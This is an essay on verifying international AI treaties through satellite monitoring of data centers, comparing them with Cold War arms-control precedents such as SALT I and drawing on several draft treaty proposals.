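Satellite photographs that show a data center's cooling capacity also show potential targets. An attacker could shut the site down without reaching the chips by destroying its chillers or substation, which usually stand in the open. Missile silos, by contrast, were built to survive anything but a close hit. Each superpower also had missile submarines that the other could not easily find, so it could tolerate having its silos photographed. AI companies have no such reserve. They could build one underground or spread it over many small sites, but it would then be much harder to monitor.

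Some strategists see this vulnerability as useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat works only if each side knows where the other's important sites are, so on this view satellite monitoring supports stability by keeping both sides exposed.

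Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared facility and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Scher and colleagues write that concentrated chips are easier to watch and to disable. Another article permits "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, and calls on the other parties not to retaliate.

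Few governments would hand such a register to a rival that had reserved the right to bomb what was on it. The precedents in the draft include the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China do. A state that took the threat seriously would also have a defensive reason to bury or scatter its chips, which would look the same as cheating from outside.

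The positions of the largest sites are already public, so a promise not to hide them would add little to an attacker's knowledge. Access to the inside of the sites would add much more, which is a point in favour of relying on satellites. Daley points out that monitors who wanted to check a training run might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are calculating. The answers could also show them which sites do military work, where the bottlenecks are and how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis.

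He compares data centers with missile silos and fermenters, two older cases from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos stood apart from civilian life and looked like nothing else, so states could check them from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a visit to the factory exposes commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. An AI data center is as big and fixed as a missile complex, but its uses are as mixed as a fermenter's. Satellites can therefore find a data center but can't show what it is being used for.

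### Pledges for data centers

Article X of the draft treaty contains both of the 1972 pledges, copied closely from the ABM Treaty but with two important changes. Neither change seems to fit how companies build and run data centers.

The first is a definition of national technical means, which the 1972 negotiators deliberately left out. The draft defines them as including "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities". This makes clear that infrared satellites count, but it creates new arguments about the other methods, because the pledge protects only methods consistent with international law. Flying a spy plane over another country without permission would still violate its airspace, as the U-2 flights did, so "aerial" may cover only flights outside the border or with permission.

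"Cyber" is the most troublesome word in the list. If Chinese intelligence broke into an American company's network to monitor its chips, the company's security staff would normally remove the intruders. Under the draft, China could call their removal interference with its national technical means. The United States could answer that the break-in was illegal and so unprotected, but states disagree about how international law applies to spying through computer networks. An agreement modelled on SALT I would be safer if it named satellites and left out hacking.

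A SALT-style bargain would also need to deal with commercial satellites, which hardly mattered to the negotiators of 1972. Blinding one with a laser while it was taking pictures for a treaty monitor should count as interference. It is less clear whether a government would be interfering if it ordered its own companies to stop selling pictures of its data centers. The order would not touch the other side's satellites, but it could do more damage than a laser to a monitor that relied on buying images. China and the United States have good satellites of their own, so the harm would fall on smaller parties.

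The draft's second change is to drop an exception in the 1972 pledges, which did not require either side to alter its current building practices. Read strictly, the draft's ban on "deliberate" concealment could cover ordinary construction such as indoor substations, Amazon's buildings without obvious fans and the tents at Meta's Prometheus site. The owners probably had commercial reasons for these designs, and the ban would lead to arguments about those reasons.

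Restoring the exception would help only briefly. Past practice was a useful baseline for silos because Soviet engineers built them to standard plans, but data center design changes with every generation of chips. A company could honestly say that it had moved its cooling equipment indoors because the new servers needed it.

A better clause might name what has to stay visible. It could require large sites to leave their main cooling equipment and power connections uncovered, and require owners to give notice of any new design that puts these indoors. Owners could be allowed to build such a design if they agreed to open the building for photographs on request, as START required for mobile missile launchers. A list like this would tell a cheat what monitors relied on, which is why Graybeal was glad that the 1972 agreements had no such list. That matters less now that Epoch AI has published its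 methods.

A company planning a data center may require suppliers, builders and local officials to sign a secrecy agreement, mostly to keep competitors and land sellers from finding out. Such an agreement doesn't hide the project from satellites, so it would probably not break the concealment pledge. Other provisions of the draft void any contract that would stop a worker from reporting a violation, but not an ordinary confidentiality agreement about the price of land. They also offer whistleblowers protection and asylum, and prohibit hiding chips, or splitting them into smaller groups, to avoid declaring them.

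Encryption could cause more trouble, because if intercepted signals count as national technical means, a company that encrypts traffic between its data centers makes them less useful, much as the Soviet Union did when it encrypted missile telemetry. START could ban encryption during missile tests because nobody needed it except to hide data from the other side, but no government could ask AI companies to send their customers' data unprotected. The pledge would have to explicitly allow routine encryption, and monitors would lose most of what they might have learned from the signals.

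So honest owners have many reasons to keep things out of sight. The 1972 pledge was useful partly because it made concealment unusual, and therefore suspicious. A similar pledge for AI would have this effect only for features that companies can easily leave in the open, such as cooling towers. Governments would also have to impose the rules on private firms by law, as the United States did in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is one reason to take seriously LaRoche and Panda's advice to start at home. A domestic law requiring companies to register large sites would also give a government something definite to declare to a rival.

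### How much to leave to satellites

Most detailed proposals give satellites a supporting role. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that a state can use satellites and other unilateral methods to track the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips and power, but that these methods are of limited use for finding out what the chips are computing. Baker and his co-authors likewise treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification. Daley starts from the visibility of data centers, but mainly because monitors who find one could then demand its records.

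Scher and colleagues trust satellites a little more. They rate satellites as very useful for checking other countries' sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and say satellites can confirm a declared site without a visit. They would still want inspectors inside declared sites and, if necessary, inside every aluminium smelter, to make sure no smelter had become a secret data center. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at AI companies and data centers. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal to rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors only to investigate anomalies.

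None of them would let satellites alone enforce a limit on training. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations could not be verified if a treaty began today, but could be verified after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would install special-purpose verification devices in data centers and set up a separate computing center that both sides had checked. Its computers would analyse sensitive data without showing it to either government.

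The mathematics for this already exists. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its data and prove to the other that the result is correct without revealing the data. A company might prove, for example, that the training runs in its records all stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. The proof would cover only the records the company supplied, so monitors would still have to know that those records included every chip.

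Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that companies will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so their conclusion is more robust than it may sound. Daley is less confident. He calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check that a monitoring system reveals little beyond whether that side is complying. He writes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this for AI data centers against a hostile state. Even a series of bare totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips break down, and a rival could store the data until it had better AI to analyse it.

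He also expects the problems to make each other worse. A state that fears spying will release less data, which will leave its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which will increase the fear of spying. Satellites could keep this cycle from starting in disputes about buildings, since neither side has to release anything, but they can't break it in disputes about training.

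How much doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm one violation could do. Under SALT I, the United States could tolerate missing a few silos because a handful of extra missiles would hardly have affected a Soviet force of about 1,500. This was the reasoning behind "adequate" verification. Scher and colleagues reject that standard for superintelligence because they think nobody can be allowed to build it even once. If they are right, catching most large violations by satellite would not be enough, and perhaps no system of inspection would be either.

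Panda and McKeon warn against judging verification by the worst case. They accept that governments find this hard when the stakes are high, as they were when the United States feared a Soviet first strike. But they think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same of AI. A government that accepts no gaps in verification will never find a treaty it considers verifiable. The older standard still makes sense for a deal that only promises warning or limits very large sites, because a rival that hid one 10 MW site would gain little compared with the sites already known.

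Panda and McKeon also describe definitions and mechanics as annoying but critical, and urge specialists to do the technical work before politicians are ready for it. Daley would model this work on the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades testing ideas later used to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. He doubts there will be that much time for AI, and suggests short trials in which laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies measure what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it detects it and what other information it reveals.
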